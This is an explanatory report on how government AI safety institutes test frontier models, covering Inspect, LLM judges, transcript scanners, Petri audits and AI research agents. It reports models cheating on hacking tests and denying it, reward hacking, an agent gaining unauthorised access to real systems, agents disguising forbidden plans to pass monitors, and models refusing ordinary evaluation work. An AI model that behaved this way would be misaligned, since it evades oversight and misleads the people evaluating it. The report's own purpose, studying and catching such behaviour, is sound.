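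Public tests remain useful for other jobs, one of which Arcadia Impact listed as checking unusual results during a testing exercise. If a new model did badly on a secret cyber test, staff could run a public coding test on it. If it scored poorly there too, even though its developer had reported excellent coding results, that would suggest a faulty connection rather than a lack of ability. For this purpose, it would hardly matter if the model had seen the coding questions before. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit that runs on Inspect, uses AI judges to search multiple-choice tests for contamination, questions that a model can answer by a shortcut, and badly written questions. It can help a team drop the worst tests, but a clean result wouldn't prove that a model had never seen the questions.

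### Bugs that spread to every user

When several governments use the same framework, a mistake in it can affect all of them. In early October 2026 AISI corrected two Inspect scorers that simplify the model's answer and the right answer before comparing them. If simplifying left nothing of the right answer, as could happen when it was only punctuation, the scorers gave full marks. Such answers are presumably rare, so most results won't have changed. But any team that used those scorers on such a question had the same error, and comparing results with another team that used Inspect wouldn't have exposed it.

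Other repairs that month concerned the evidence itself. One stopped an agent's commands from bypassing the transcript and the checks on its output. Even a careful reviewer would miss commands that were left out of the transcript. Abbas and colleagues raised the broader worry that evaluators may all overlook the same abilities if they all use the same collection of tests.

Defenders of open software can answer that private frameworks have bugs too, with fewer people to find them, and that one fix to shared software reaches every user. I find this argument convincing for faults that cause a visible failure, such as a model that stops responding. It's weaker for faults that produce a plausible but wrong score, because users have no reason to report them. If a scorer turns out to be wrong, a team can recompute the scores from its stored logs without running the models again, but it can't recover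 commands missing from the logs.

A team can also keep using one version of Inspect until it has finished comparing a set of models, because an update may change the scores. One October release changed the order in which some tests present text and images, and AISI warned that this might shift baselines. But a team that stays on an old version misses security fixes. The same month's updates stopped Docker sandboxes from writing to the host computer's files by default, and changed how Inspect reads files from a sandbox so that an agent could no longer fill the host's disk. A careful team would have to apply the security fixes separately or update and rerun its baselines, and either option takes engineering time that the shared software was supposed to save.

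### Who does the upkeep

Inspect changes quickly because the models change quickly. AISI's changelog lists eleven releases between 6 and 31 October 2026, four of which could break users' existing code. In 2025 the maintainers of Inspect Evals had to repeat their manual checks whenever someone updated a test, and they hoped to automate them. They relied on volunteers for much of the new work. AISI paid for development and maintenance, and the foundation Open Philanthropy paid for coordinating the volunteers. Abbas and colleagues acknowledged that a central collection could become a single point of failure.

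Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains Inspect Evals and accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance, according to its *inspect-evals 0.22.0*. Other users can report faults and send in logs that demonstrate them. Since May 2026, new tests have stayed in their authors' own repositories, and Inspect Evals lists them in a shared register. Both changes probably reduce the central maintainers' work, but keeping new tests in separate repositories also makes each one depend on its author, who may lose interest once the research is finished.

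The open licence offers some protection, because any government could copy the code and continue developing it if the maintainers stopped work, which it couldn't do with a company's private product. AISI also has a strong reason to keep funding Inspect while its own evaluations run on it. Even so, a basic tool of American model testing depends partly on a British budget. If that funding ended, CAISI could keep its copy of Inspect, but some of its few dozen staff would have to take over the continual repairs that new models require.

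## AI systems that grade answers and read transcripts

After a framework such as Inspect has run a test, someone still has to work out what happened in each run. A program that checks for a hidden flag can't detect whether the agent found it the way the test's designers intended, or assess whether a written answer about chemistry shows real understanding. Evaluators increasingly use language models for both jobs. LLM judges grade the answers, and transcript scanners search the record of a run for specific things, such as a refusal, a broken tool or cheating. Some scanners are plain text searches, and the others are LLM judges that read transcripts instead of answers.

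### Marking answers

A judge marking an open-ended answer receives the question, the answer, a rubric and often a few answers that people have already marked. It returns a score, usually with reasons. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about where statisticians chose to reinforce aircraft in the Second World War. An answer of only "the areas with the least bullet holes" might earn 3 out of 10. To earn 9 or 10, an answer has to explain that aircraft hit in those places often never came back. A text search could hardly tell which answer is better, but a language model may be able to.

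*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for testing AI judges and summarizes earlier research on them. Judges can approach human levels of agreement, and a simple rubric often works as well as a more elaborate method. But their marks can change with the wording of the instructions. They also tend to reward long answers, misjudge how confident they should be, and sometimes report things that aren't in the text. AISI's *LLM judges on trial* (July 2025) reports that judges also tend to give higher marks to certain styles and keywords, and to answers from their own model family.

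Teams usually check a judge by running it on answers that an expert has already marked and measuring how often the two agree. The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether the judge's mistakes are random or systematic. Suppose two judges each agree with the expert on 90 answers out of 100. One makes its ten mistakes at random, and the other always gives long answers too much credit. Adding more questions will average out the first judge's mistakes, but the second will still favour a wordy model over a concise one.

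AISI's framework separates the two with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor contributes to a mark. The simplest version has one factor, which is who did the marking:

φ = β₀ + β₁X

X is +1 for the judge and −1 for the person. φ is a position on a continuous quality scale, and the method estimates the cutpoints that divide this scale into the ten possible marks. The chance of getting mark j or lower is the logistic function of cⱼ − φ, where cⱼ is the cutpoint just above j. The judge's φ minus the person's φ is 2β₁. If β₀ is 0, β₁ is −0.5 and the cutpoint between marks 6 and 7 is at 0, an answer has a 62% chance of getting a 7 or better from the person and a 38% chance from the judge. If 7 is the pass mark, replacing the person with the judge lowers the pass rate by almost 25 percentage points.

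The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for β₁ instead of a single figure. If the whole range is below zero, there is strong evidence that the judge is stricter than the person. If the whole range is very close to zero, the team can treat the two as equivalent. Dubois and colleagues mention a common convention that an effect smaller than about 0.18 on this scale doesn't matter in practice. An effect that small would change a 50% pass rate by less than five points. A government that has to justify a threshold might still want a stricter limit.

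The team can also add a factor for which model wrote each answer, so that it can compare the models and check the judge in one analysis. A factor for answer length shows how much credit the judge gives for extra words. The team can test whether disagreements cluster on certain questions, which would suggest that the rubric is unclear there. Dubois and colleagues used only simulated data, so their examples show how to check a judge but don't measure how good AISI's own judges are.

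Checking an AI judge against human marks saves time if the judge then marks far more answers than people did. At five minutes an answer, an expert needs about eight hours to mark 100 answers and 833 hours to mark 10,000. But a judge that works well on history questions may not work well on biology questions, so each new subject needs its own set of human marks.

### What pass rates leave out

Most of AISI's published results are pass rates, the share of tasks a model solves. These can give the wrong impression of a model even when every answer is graded accurately. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* (October 2025) explains that a low rate can reflect refusals, software bugs or poor elicitation instead of a lack of skill.

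To see how much this mattered, AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from its private hacking tests, in which nine models from two unnamed developers each attempted 71 tasks ten times. Staff first read some of the failed attempts themselves and noticed that a model labelled B4 often refused to take part. They then found that about 30% of B4's transcripts were some 800 messages long, and that 95% of the model's messages in those were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typically entered these refusals through the tool for submitting flags, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve the tasks it had never tried, though the pass rate alone might have suggested that the model was bad at hacking.

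Other models gave up less obviously. On the unsolved tasks that AISI scanned, three models used between 20% and 60% of their messages to declare the task impossible, ask for more information or tell the user what to do. Two reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, although staff had set it to high. Both problems suggest that a better set-up might have improved these models' performance.

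People and simple programs did most of this investigation. Staff found B4's refusals by reading transcripts, and measured them with message counts and keyword searches. The LLM scanner covered only some of the transcripts and looked at one message at a time. AISI accepted its labels as accurate for the write-up but acknowledged that validating them would have been better. A small team could copy the counting in an afternoon, and probably should before paying for anything more sophisticated.

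### CAISI's three reviewers

Counting and keyword searches work well for refusals because models often refuse in the same few phrases. Cheating takes more forms, and a reader may have to understand the task to recognise it. CAISI wanted to find cheating in its own evaluations, but it had tested too many models on too many tasks for people to read every transcript. In the system it described in November 2025, three reviewer models read each transcript. Each reviewer gets:

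- a rubric for that particular test, which lists the kinds of cheating staff expect, gives examples of what does and doesn't count, and has an "other" category for surprises;
- the transcript itself;
- the original score and information about the intended solution.

For each category that applies, a reviewer returns a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. It can also mark cases where cheating led directly to a successful solution. The system then combines the three sets of scores, and CAISI reported the cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

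Suppose two reviewers report cheating with confidence 9 and 7, and a third finds none, which counts as zero. The average is 5.3, and the case makes the list. Scores of 10, 4 and zero average 4.7, so that case doesn't make the list, even though one reviewer was certain. A lower cut-off would include it, along with more false alarms. A team that mainly worries about missing cases of cheating could set a low cut-off and have people read more of the borderline cases.

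NIST reported that the reviewers became more reliable once they had the intended solution. Without it, a clever solution can look much like a shortcut. But written solutions can leak into training data, as public tests can, so NIST suggested that test designers could share them only on request.

CAISI looked for two types of cheating: finding information that gives away the answer, and exploiting a gap in the scoring to get credit without doing the task properly. The first type led to success in at least 0.3% of its logs for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and at least 0.1% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair. On Cybench, CAISI identified three cases for OpenAI's GPT-5 and one for its older model o3. So few cases barely change an average score, but a single false success on the hardest task in a set could mislead a government into thinking a model has a new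 ability.

### Building a scanner and checking it

Other teams can build their own scanners with Inspect Scout, an open-source tool from AISI and Meridian Labs. CAISI helped shape its features, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. Scout runs scanners over thousands of transcripts in parallel. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists ready-made scanners for refusals, attempts to use tools that aren't there, and evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell it is being tested.

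Staff from AISI, CAISI, METR and several other organisations set out a method for using Scout in seven steps. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, illustrate it with a scanner for refusals on Cybench:

1. **Decide what the analysis is for.** Scores were lower than expected, and the team wanted to know whether it could trust them.
2. **Organise the logs.** The team put them in a database and removed incomplete runs.
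3. **Read some.** Agents were declining steps as "too dangerous". A keyword search found a few such cases but missed refusals in other words.
4. **Make the question specific.** The general worry about the scores became a question about how often agents refused.
5. **Write the scanner.** It sorted transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to a persistent refusal that left the task untried.
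6. **Validate it.** The team compared its labels with human ones.
7. **Use the results.** A team can rerun the tasks that a model refused, or test whether refusals explain the low scores.

The fifth step needs several rounds of trial and error. At first the scanner sometimes continued the hacking challenge instead of classifying the transcript, so the team clarified its instructions. Scanners also report things that aren't in the transcript. Requiring them to cite the relevant messages reduces these errors. Dubois and colleagues recommend splitting long transcripts into pieces, since language models often overlook material in the middle of a long text.

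To validate a scanner, people label a set of transcripts and compare their labels with the scanner's. The set should include clear cases, borderline cases and every category in the rubric. It should also include transcripts the scanner didn't flag, because otherwise the team can't tell what the scanner misses. Ideally, people label the transcripts without knowing the scanner's results. One careful person may be enough for a factual question, such as whether a tool worked. Several people should label something as subjective as harmfulness, and the team should look into their disagreements.

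The comparison measures precision, the share of flagged transcripts that have the fault, and recall, the share of faulty transcripts that the scanner flags. F1 combines the two into one score, which equals 1 when the scanner makes no mistakes. The refusal scanner had an F1 of 0.998 on 400 samples when it only had to decide whether a refusal had occurred, and it chose the right one of the four categories 99% of the time.

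The result is excellent, but refusals are an easy target because they are fairly objective. A researcher on the project supplied the human labels. After seeing the results, the team also refined one of its definitions and compared the scanner with the same validation set again, so any improvement may partly reflect tuning to that set. A stricter test would have used new transcripts. The paper also identifies the validated model as GPT-5 in one place and Claude Sonnet 4 in another. This matters because Dubois and colleagues themselves advise teams to validate a scanner again whenever they change its underlying model. They list the right size for a validation set as an open question in the field.

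### What a scanner saves

The time a scanner saves depends on how rare the fault is and how often the scanner wrongly flags a sound transcript. Suppose a team has 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain a serious fault. Its scanner catches 90% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
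| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Reading all 10,000 transcripts at ten minutes each would take 1,667 hours. Reading only the 585 flagged ones would take 98 hours. Most of that time would go to false alarms, because sound transcripts outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would reduce the reading to 32 hours.

Hardly any team would read all 10,000 transcripts, so it is fairer to compare the scanner with reading a sample. A team that spent the same 98 hours reading 585 transcripts chosen at random would find about six of the faults, compared with 90 using the scanner.

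But the team also has to check that the scanner's recall is 90%. If the team labels 400 transcripts for validation, that takes another 67 hours and reduces the total saving from seventeenfold to tenfold. The recall estimate is also imprecise when faults are rare. If the validation set contains 20 faulty transcripts and the scanner catches 18, measured recall is 90%, but true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The scanner might then miss between one and 32 of the 100 faults.

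Checking the unflagged transcripts directly is slow. About one in 940 has a fault, so someone who spent 83 hours reading 500 of them would have a 59% chance of finding no faults, and that result would be weak evidence that there were none. A team that needs to claim that a set of transcripts has no faults could add faulty ones of its own and see how many the scanner finds, though artificial faults may be easier to spot than real ones.

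Ten minutes is also optimistic. Many of the transcripts in AISI's hacking study were longer than 10,000 words, which takes 40 minutes to read at a normal speed. Message numbers let a reader go straight to the suspicious passage in a flagged transcript.

### Runs too long to read

Some runs are so long that reading one would take months. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) analysed such a run in *Transect*. AI agents generated almost 13 million tokens (short pieces of text), which would take roughly 650 hours to read. The main agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, had to write a machine-learning paper from a research brief. It handed work to sub-agents 79 times, and they produced 89% of the text.

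Transect is an open-source tool that AISI built on Scout and released in October 2026. It numbers each of the main agent's outputs and arranges everything else along that sequence. Simple programs extract recorded facts, such as when a sub-agent started or a human operator sent a message. LLM judges then label each output with an activity from a list the team defined in advance. A reviewer can use the resulting timeline to see what the agents were doing, find an unusual stretch and trace it back to the original text.

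The timeline showed that the agent spent a long stretch at the start of this run sorting out permissions and tools. Writing and reviewing the manuscript took about three-quarters of the tokens, and the judge labelled only two of 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis. The agent may have done little original thinking, or the judge may have missed it, because each output could have only one main label and a hypothesis might appear in passing. Pilditch and colleagues left both explanations open and called a missing label weak evidence that something was absent.

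In a check that didn't depend on a judge's opinion, Pilditch and colleagues looked up the manuscript's references in public registries. They could not confirm 18 of the 46, compared with 4 of 69 in the human-written paper behind the brief. An unconfirmed reference isn't necessarily invented, but the check gave a reviewer a specific list to look up.

Pilditch and colleagues tested the labels by having the judge classify every output five times. All five labels matched for about 82% of outputs, and a reviewer can treat the rest with more caution. This shows that the labels are repeatable, but they could still be wrong. If the definition of a hypothesis is too narrow, for example, the judge will miss the same outputs on every pass. The judge and the agent were both Claude Opus 4.7, so they may have shared blind spots. The team would have needed independent human labels to find out how often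 the judge's labels were wrong.

Tools like Transect let analysts choose the judge, the categories and the length of text the judge receives, and different choices might lead to different conclusions about the same run. Pilditch and colleagues see this as a threat to reproducibility. Transect stores the definitions, settings and judges' responses so that others can inspect them. A government could use this record if a company disputed its findings, provided it had also kept the original transcript.

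### Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts

A developer has far more transcripts than a government team. In 2026, Anthropic looked for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cyber evaluations. The tests should have had no internet connection, but some had one by mistake. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for relevant ones, and reported three incidents in July. In August, staff collecting material for METR found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, from tests with internet access. These contained a fourth incident.

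Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. People taking ten minutes per transcript would have needed about 1.5 million hours, or some 900 working years. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

This is the clearest example of a search that would have been impossible without a model, and of how such a search can go wrong before the model reads anything. The July scan failed because the transcripts never reached the reviewing stage. The larger scan would also have missed any incident without the expected signs, because Claude saw fewer than 2% of the transcripts. Finding the four known cases again is reassuring, but four is a small number, and Anthropic knew what they looked like when it designed the search.

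Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three main incidents. One type of monitor, which relies on the model's written reasoning, would have missed the most worrying one. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor relied on that claim and reported that no real harm was occurring. This monitor caught the other two incidents. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

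In a further experiment, Anthropic showed the results of individual tool calls to fresh copies of the same model, without the earlier conversation. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. An evaluation team could use the same approach by having one judge read only the actions and their results, and another read the whole transcript. A person could then review the cases where the judges disagreed. This would cost more, and the team would still need the judge that reads the whole transcript, because some faults make sense only in context.

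### Cheating in AISI's cyber tests

For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), AISI staff used an LLM monitor to look for cheating in tests of hacking skill. In these tests, a model has to break into systems, but only within limits. AISI counted a model as cheating when it went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule to reach its goal by a shortcut. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive, and nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

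The monitor read each model's reasoning and actions, and labelled both individual steps and whole runs. AISI revised it several times to reduce false alarms, then tried it on examples of cheating that people had found, to estimate how many it missed. All five models attempted to cheat in some runs. The rates come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*:

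| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

For GPT-5.4 this was 67 of 475 runs, and the other percentages are also consistent with 475 runs per model. With that many runs, chance could easily explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. AISI saw no clear link between ability and cheating, and thought that how a developer trains a model matters a good deal.

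AISI regards the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts, but this is true only if there were fewer false alarms than misses. If 5% of runs contained an attempt, a monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would report 9%, almost twice the true figure. AISI's work on reducing false alarms therefore matters as much for these results as its check for misses. The rates also can't be compared directly with CAISI's 0.3% and 0.1%, which count only cheating that led to a successful solution.

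AISI tried two methods that took fewer resources, but neither was reliable. The first was to ask the model afterwards whether it had done anything suspicious or forbidden. Models didn't consistently admit to it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. The second was to read the model's reasoning. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of cheating in 40% of cases. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it couldn't have relied on this method for those models.

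AISI still has people review transcripts for every capability evaluation it publishes, to make sure that cheating has not inflated the result. As far as it knows, no model has cheated successfully in its reported results. Reading 475 transcripts at ten minutes each would take one person 79 hours, or two working weeks. Reading only the runs that the monitor flagged would take six to eleven hours per model. Saving most of that time therefore depends on trusting the monitor about the runs it didn't flag, and AISI expects detection to get harder as models find less obvious ways to cheat. It also worries that pressure to publish quickly may leave evaluators too little time for this work.

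### METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol

AISI said that cheating had significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. In its June 2026 post on the model's time horizon, METR said it didn't consider its figures robust. A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. To estimate it, METR has to decide whether each run counts as a success, and it isn't obvious how to count a run that involved cheating.

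Suppose a model passes 60 out of 100 runs on tasks that take a person eight hours, and 30 of those passes involved cheating. If the evaluator counts the cheating runs as successes, the pass rate is 60% and the model's horizon is longer than eight hours. If it counts them as failures, the rate is 30% and the horizon is well under eight hours. Leaving them out gives 30 passes in 70 runs, or 43%, which puts the horizon a little under eight hours. But if the model cheats mostly on the tasks it finds hardest, the remaining runs are on easier tasks and 43% is too high.

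Even if a perfect scanner identified all 30 runs, the evaluator would still have these three answers, because a transcript of a model cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. To find out, the evaluator has to close the loophole and rerun the tasks while it still has access to the model.

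## AI assistants that write, run and analyse evaluations

Closing a loophole in a test and running it again is engineering work, and AI models can now do a good deal of it. They can also take on parts of an evaluation that go well beyond marking answers and reading transcripts. An evaluation team might use them in three ways:

- Coding agents such as Claude Code write and repair software, including tests and the systems that run them.
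- Automated auditors invent test scenarios, play them out with the model under test and report what it did.
- AI research assistants run whole studies. They start from a question, design and carry out experiments, and write up the results.

Someone using a coding agent can check its work every few minutes, but an AI research assistant may work for days before anyone looks. A poor early decision can therefore waste a week's work.

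### AISI's search of its own research platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes a two-week exercise in which the institute's engineering, security and cyber teams used frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform. They worked on a staging copy, which had the same defences as the real platform but no real data or users. They assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. The staff tried three methods:

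| Method | What the staff did | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | Pointed a commercial coding agent at the platform's source code | The most reports of serious flaws, many of them false alarms |
| Autonomous attack | Built an evaluation in Inspect in which an agent attacked the platform by itself | Found a way into other users' data |
| Supervised attack | Had a security researcher direct a coding agent and approve each action | Found the same weakness |

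The five-step attack let an ordinary user reach other people's work without those people doing anything. One model found it using under £150 of tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000 worth. AISI's engineers could follow the attack once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They fixed this flaw and several others.

The code review needed the least preparation but took the most staff time. An engineer who knew the code well found that many of the flaws the model reported were less serious than described or impossible to exploit. Some were trade-offs that AISI had made on purpose, and in other cases a different part of the code already prevented the problem. The team filtered some reports through a second model, but its engineers still had to check the findings against the code and the live system, which only the most experienced people could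 do.

An agent that has broken into a system has demonstrated the flaw, but someone still has to test a code reviewer's report. If a review produces 60 alarming reports and each takes a senior engineer an hour to check, the checking takes more than a week and a half of the engineer's time, which probably costs more than all the tokens in AISI's project. AISI didn't publish the number of false alarms or the hours its staff spent, so the cost of checking can't be calculated from its project.

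AISI's staff also use coding agents in their everyday work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) drew on logs of Claude Code use inside the institute, and mentioned that a Claude model had twice refused to help with AISI's own research. In February 2026, AISI published a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit on how much AI models raise productivity, but it covered common workplace tasks, not evaluation. CAISI has described using models to review transcripts, which is a narrower job. None of these accounts compares the time an evaluation takes with and without an assistant, and none covers the EU's AI Office.

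### How an automated auditor works

Petri is an open-source automated auditor that researchers at Anthropic released in October 2025. It uses three models. The auditor runs the test, the target is the model under test, and the judge scores the transcript. An audit goes like this:

1. A person writes a description of the situation and the behaviour to look for, such as whether a coding agent will cheat on a task it can't complete.
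2. The auditor fills in the details. It writes the target's instructions, decides which tools the target will seem to have, and sends a first message as though it came from a user.
3. The target replies or asks to use a tool. No tool actually runs. The auditor makes up a plausible result, such as the contents of a file, and sends that back.
4. The auditor carries on the conversation and adapts to the target's replies. If the target refuses or remarks that this looks like a test, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else.
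5. The conversation ends when the auditor finishes or reaches a limit, often 30 or 60 turns.
6. The judge reads the transcript and scores the behaviour, usually from 1 to 10.

Staff who build such a test by hand have to create every file, tool and reply in advance. With Petri, they can write a paragraph and the auditor generates the rest as the test runs, so they can run far more tests. For *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), researchers ran 100 audits for each of 15 kinds of bad behaviour, or 1,500 for each version of a model. A person would need 250 hours to hold that many conversations at ten minutes each.

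However, the 1,500 audits provide less information than 1,500 independent ones would, because audits for the same kind of behaviour tend to get similar scores. If the correlation within each kind were only 0.1, they would be worth about as much as 138 independent audits. After allowing for this clustering, *Alignment Forecasting* does not claim that its way of editing a model's training data worked better than leaving the data alone.

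Going back to an earlier point in a conversation also complicates scoring, because one audit can then contain several versions of that conversation. Suppose the target's remark that it is being tested appears in the first two versions but not in the third. The rate is zero if only the last version counts, 100% if the remark can appear in any version, and 67% if the three versions are averaged. Souly and colleagues report all three measures for this reason.

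Petri is better at testing how a model behaves than what it can do, because the auditor makes up the results of every tool call. If the target tried to break into a computer, the auditor would have to decide whether the attack had worked. Some newer auditors, such as *ANCHOR* (2026), avoid this by working with real command-line agents in a live environment.

### AISI's version of Petri

AISI wanted to test whether models would sabotage safety research if an AI company used them as research assistants. The standard version of Petri often produced unconvincing scenarios, in which the auditor gave the model being tested suspiciously convenient tools, returned obviously fake results, or didn't behave like a real user. A model that notices these flaws may behave better than it would in real use.

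Souly and colleagues therefore fixed in advance some of the details the auditor had been improvising. They examined the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers, and copied Claude Code's tools and its way of managing long conversations. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, still played the user and made up the results of tool calls, but now worked within a close imitation of Claude Code.

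Each scenario combined four parts: the goal of the research, the method, whether the research might lead to the target's replacement, and whether the target worked alone or with a user. A few options for each part can produce many scenarios. For example, six goals, five methods and two options for each of the other parts would give 120.

To check how realistic the simulation was, they ran tasks from AISI's own Claude Code logs through it. Then they showed models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios remained easier to recognise, largely because few real users ask for help with anything so sensitive.

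The auditor sometimes changed what the team was measuring. It was instructed to look for misbehaviour, and in one case it turned a harmless task about improving a model's mathematics into one about doing pupils' homework instead of helping them learn. Targets sometimes refused the altered task. Anyone who looked only at the refusal rate would have attributed the problem to the target, although the auditor had caused it. For a set of comparison scenarios, AISI removed the instruction to look for misbehaviour and told the auditor not to do so.

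People also had to check the judge, which labelled some runs as sabotage. They reviewed a sample of these runs and found only false alarms. In most of them, the target had done something less than ideal for a defensible reason. AISI had no confirmed case of sabotage to tune the judge on, so it relied on human review for this result. With Petri, staff didn't have to write the conversations, but they still had to copy a commercial product, design the scenarios, test the realism and read transcripts. A second evaluation could reuse most of the engineering, but staff would probably have to read the new transcripts.

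### How much the set-up changes the result

An auditor's findings also depend on the information it receives. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test coding agents for three behaviours: following harmful instructions, supporting a bad code change under user pressure, and reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround on an impossible task. They tried four pairs of auditor and target, usually with 20 audits for each combination, and averaged the scores of three judges from different developers.

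Some auditors could browse a real codebase, which earlier research had found made scenarios more realistic. With this access, the average reward-hacking score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8 in the two pairs where the target had noticeably reward hacked without it. Other auditors could read transcripts of the target's behaviour on a related public test, which raised the reward-hacking score in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. The transcripts themselves contributed little, since most of the increase remained when auditors received only the abstract of the paper that introduced the test, probably because the abstract gave them ideas for scenarios. Neither the codebase nor the transcripts had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours.

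Petri is more useful for finding bad behaviour than for measuring how common it is. With the same auditor, target and judges, a government team that supplied a codebase might have reported that a model hardly ever cheats, while a team that didn't would have reported a moderate problem. Staff can read the transcript of an alarming result and judge it themselves, but a low average might only mean that the auditor never tried the right scenario.

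The judges agreed moderately well about behaviour, with a coefficient between 0.63 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Slater and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 5, their first choice of judge, because it refused so often. OpenAI's systems also blocked GPT-5.6 Sol from acting as auditor in many of the tests of harmful instructions because the tests looked like a cybersecurity risk.

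### Research with a score to improve

AI research assistants have done best on problems where a program can score each attempt. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 could retrain small open-weight models to correct ten faults, such as giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs or making claims that a source doesn't support.

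Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results of its own. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored it. The agents never saw the test questions and didn't know one of the tests existed. On that test, the top method improved on the original model for all ten faults.

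For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five would cost $128 over 6.4 hours, excluding the cost of graphics processors. One researcher cost $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours.

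The comparison also favours the agents in other ways. They could see how each method scored and try again, but the researchers could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues don't regard the comparison as a direct contest, and suggest that people could choose the tests and refine the methods agents find.

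The same kind of agent could suit elicitation, where the goal is also to raise a score. Agents could try hundreds of prompts, tools and training methods on a new model overnight.

Staff would have to watch for cheating by the agents as well as by the model under test. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by luck. In other cases, agents built training data that imitated a test, or disguised a forbidden plan so that it would pass review. None of the methods the researchers reported involved cheating, but a Claude model searched for the cheating and may have missed some cases. In elicitation, a lucky rerun would make a model look more capable than it is, so the team would need to repeat the highest-scoring attempt on new tasks.

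This success doesn't extend to building a test for a new danger. People had chosen the ten faults and checked the tests before the agents started. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to improve when no test exists.

In one of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data to improve the Petri results of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The early version reached an alignment score of 65%, close to the 72% of the model that Anthropic released after its full training. If developers train their models to do well under Petri, a government that uses Petri may see good scores that don't reflect the model's behaviour elsewhere. Changes to Petri like AISI's may help, because the developer hasn't trained the model on the changed version.

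### Research without a score

AISI took part in a harder test of AI research assistants, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the main question from each of two papers that were not yet public. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agent's work as if they were reviewing it for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question came from AISI researchers and was about how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other came from the University of Toronto and was about how to detect when new data differs from the data a model was built for.

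The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days for each question, $3,000 in model fees, graphics processors and internet access. It did all the engineering, except that people had to fix one bug in the software that ran it. It surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing systems, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. It did better than the researchers' colleagues had predicted, as nine out of eleven had expected it to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve.

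The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving the one on AISI's question 2 out of 6 and the one on Toronto's 1 out of 6. The agent's first ideas resembled their own, but it dropped the promising ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. On AISI's question, it planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. It asked AI reviewers for criticism, and they identified many of the faults the authors later found. The agent then added caveats and narrowed its claims instead of starting again. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

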